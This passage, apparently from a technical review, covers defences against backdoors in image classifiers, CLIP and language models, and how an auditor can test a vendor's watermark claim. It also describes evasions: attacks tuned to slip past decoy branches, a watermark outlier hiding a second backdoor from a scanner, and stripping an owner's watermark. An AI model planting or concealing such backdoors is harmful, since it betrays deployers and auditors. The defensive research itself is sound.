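The stamp can also expose triggered pictures. The operator runs each picture through the model with and without the stamp and rejects the picture if the answers differ. This caught 94.37% of triggered pictures and rejected 3.39% of clean ones, most of which the model would have misclassified. The stamp only suppresses the attacker's backdoor and doesn't remove it from the model.

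Here, a known trigger reveals an unknown one only because the two appeared together in the training data. An ordinary ownership trigger has no such connection to the attacker's trigger. Even the stamp fails if too few triggered pictures carry it during training. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data and the defender selected only 1%, two attacks still succeeded about 80% of the time.

Other defenders change the training process to make triggered pictures easier to find. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) argues against waiting for traces of an attack to appear on their own, since attackers can design attacks that leave few traces. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), confusion training adds clean pictures with random labels. These labels disrupt what the model learns about ordinary objects but leave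 the link between trigger and target intact. If the model can still predict a picture's label, the picture probably has a trigger.

A defender can also add a part to the network that learns the backdoor in place of the main model. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a honeypot module that does this during fine-tuning. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a decoy branch, and reports that it cut the success rates of three image attacks from 91–100% to zero. But such traps work best when attackers don't know about them. When an attacker optimised the attack to keep the decoy from learning it, the main branch responded to 99.84% of triggered pictures and the decoy to only 55.59%.

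### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

Three recent methods for language models plant a known backdoor and then train it away, which also removes most of the unknown one.

Iwahana and colleagues train the model to give the same harmful answers to "BadMagic" as to the attacker's trigger, then fine-tune it to refuse when "BadMagic" appears. This also removes the attacker's backdoor because backdoors with the same purpose change the model's internal activity in similar ways. For triggers of the same type, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, since removing a planted backdoor that caused insults didn't reliably remove one that caused harmful answers.

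Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need this knowledge. It plants two triggers that both produce the neutral phrase "What can I say" and pulls their representations together in the model's last layer. The attacker's trigger then tends to produce the same phrase, because the new response overwrites the old one. Further training replaces the phrase with normal answers.

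In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a model to respond to each of four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", with a string of random words. Examples with these triggers make up 4% of the training data. A second round of training with 128 clean examples then teaches the model to answer normally despite the triggers.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. It includes PDB, an earlier defensive backdoor, as Lin and colleagues tested it.

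| Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | Three language models, harmful answers | 55–93 | 0–7 |
| Locphylax | Three language models, average | 96.6 | 4.4 |
| PDB | Same models and attacks as Locphylax | 96.6 | 32.3 |
| Kim and Lee's four triggers | Llama2-7B, rude answers | 84–96 | 0–1 |

These are large reductions, but the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the defence. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the planted one. Kim and Lee's method also lowered the share of good answers to ordinary instructions, by one to six percentage points on Qwen3-8B with rude answers. Lin and colleagues leave vision-language models to future work.

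Locphylax might also detect an attacker's backdoor. Before the final training step, an input that produced "What can I say" without either of the defender's triggers would probably contain the attacker's trigger. Lin and colleagues use the overwriting effect only for removal, and they found it incomplete without the extra step that pulls the triggers together. One could test detection by measuring how often the attacker's trigger produces the phrase and how often ordinary inputs do.

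None of these three methods leaves behind a trigger that could prove ownership, because each disables the attacker's trigger by removing the defender's. A thief who suspects a backdoor watermark could also use these methods, planting and then removing a trigger of her own in the hope that the owner's disappears with it. Locphylax would suit her best because it doesn't require knowing what response the owner's trigger produces.

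### When the vendor says it is a watermark

Suppose an online marketplace pays a vendor to tune CLIP to sort sellers' pictures into ten classes, including "toy" and "weapon". An auditor runs CLIP-Inspector, which flags "toy". A faint pattern makes the model classify 93% of unrelated pictures as toys. The vendor says this is its ownership watermark and hands over the trigger.

The auditor can first check whether the vendor's trigger makes the model answer "toy". If it doesn't, it can't explain the alarm. She can then tune 20 clean prompts for the same ten classes and test both patterns on them. If the recovered pattern also works on these prompts, it probably exploits a weakness in CLIP itself. If the vendor's trigger works on them too, it is poor evidence of ownership.

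Next, she can train a copy of the model to ignore the vendor's trigger and test the recovered pattern again. If the pattern still works, the watermark doesn't fully explain the alarm. If it stops working, the pattern and the trigger may activate the same backdoor, or they may belong to separate ones. Iwahana and colleagues showed that training against one trigger can disable a separately planted one with the same purpose.

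None of these tests can show who planted the trigger or why. A trigger that proves ownership by making the model describe any picture as a "toy" would also let a seller list a weapon as a toy, even if the vendor meant no harm.

Before delivery, the vendor could commit to the trigger, the response and the exact model file, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash of all three. If she later reveals a trigger, response and file that match the hash, she didn't invent the explanation after the alarm. Without a commitment, a trigger that works could still be a counterfeit, computed to activate a backdoor left by a dishonest employee or a poisoned dataset.

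However, a vendor who planned an attack could commit to the attack trigger in advance. In the full-control scenario of Guo and colleagues, the trainer adds a backdoor to keep some control over the model after delivery. The trainer's commitment shows when she chose the trigger, but not that the trigger is safe or that the customer agreed to it. The auditor needs the contract to confirm the customer's agreement.

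If the trigger works, the commitment is valid and the contract mentions the watermark, then the alarm for "toy" has an innocent explanation. The chance of some other backdoor goes back to roughly what it was before the scan, but not to zero, since a model can hold several triggers. Iwahana and colleagues put three attack triggers and their own trigger into one Llama model, and each worked on 66% to 96% of requests. Huang and colleagues' tests on poisoned training data included CLIP models with three triggers and several targets.

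The watermark can even hide a second backdoor from the scan. CLIP-Inspector compares each class with the average of all classes, and a very strong outlier raises both the average and the spread. Suppose that eight of the ten classes have the same raw score, "toy" scores 5 points more because of the watermark, and "book" scores 2 points more because of an undeclared backdoor. The standardised scores are then

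$$z_{\text{toy}}=\frac{5-0.7}{1.55}\approx2.8,\qquad z_{\text{book}}=\frac{2-0.7}{1.55}\approx0.8 .$$

Only "toy" is above the threshold of 2. If the auditor leaves out the declared class and standardises the other nine again, "book" scores 2.8. She should still check that its pattern works on at least half of the pictures, since some class always has the highest score. With 50 classes, "book" would have scored about 2.5 even with "toy" included, so this problem mainly affects short lists of classes.

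Rescoring doesn't help if the attacker also chose "toy" as the target, because the search returns only one pattern per class and the watermark already explains the one for "toy". The auditor could rescan the copy she trained to ignore the vendor's trigger. If "toy" still stands out, there may be a second backdoor with the same target. If it doesn't, that copy is probably safer to use than the delivered model, but the vendor may object because the copy no longer carries the ownership proof.

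Even a clean second scan wouldn't rule out an undetectable backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes more such theoretical attacks, including some on language models. The marketplace could reduce its risk by asking for a watermark that doesn't change the predicted class, such as SWAP's, which uses the order of extra classes. An auditor could then treat any pattern that makes the model classify weapons as toys as a fault, whatever the vendor says about its purpose.
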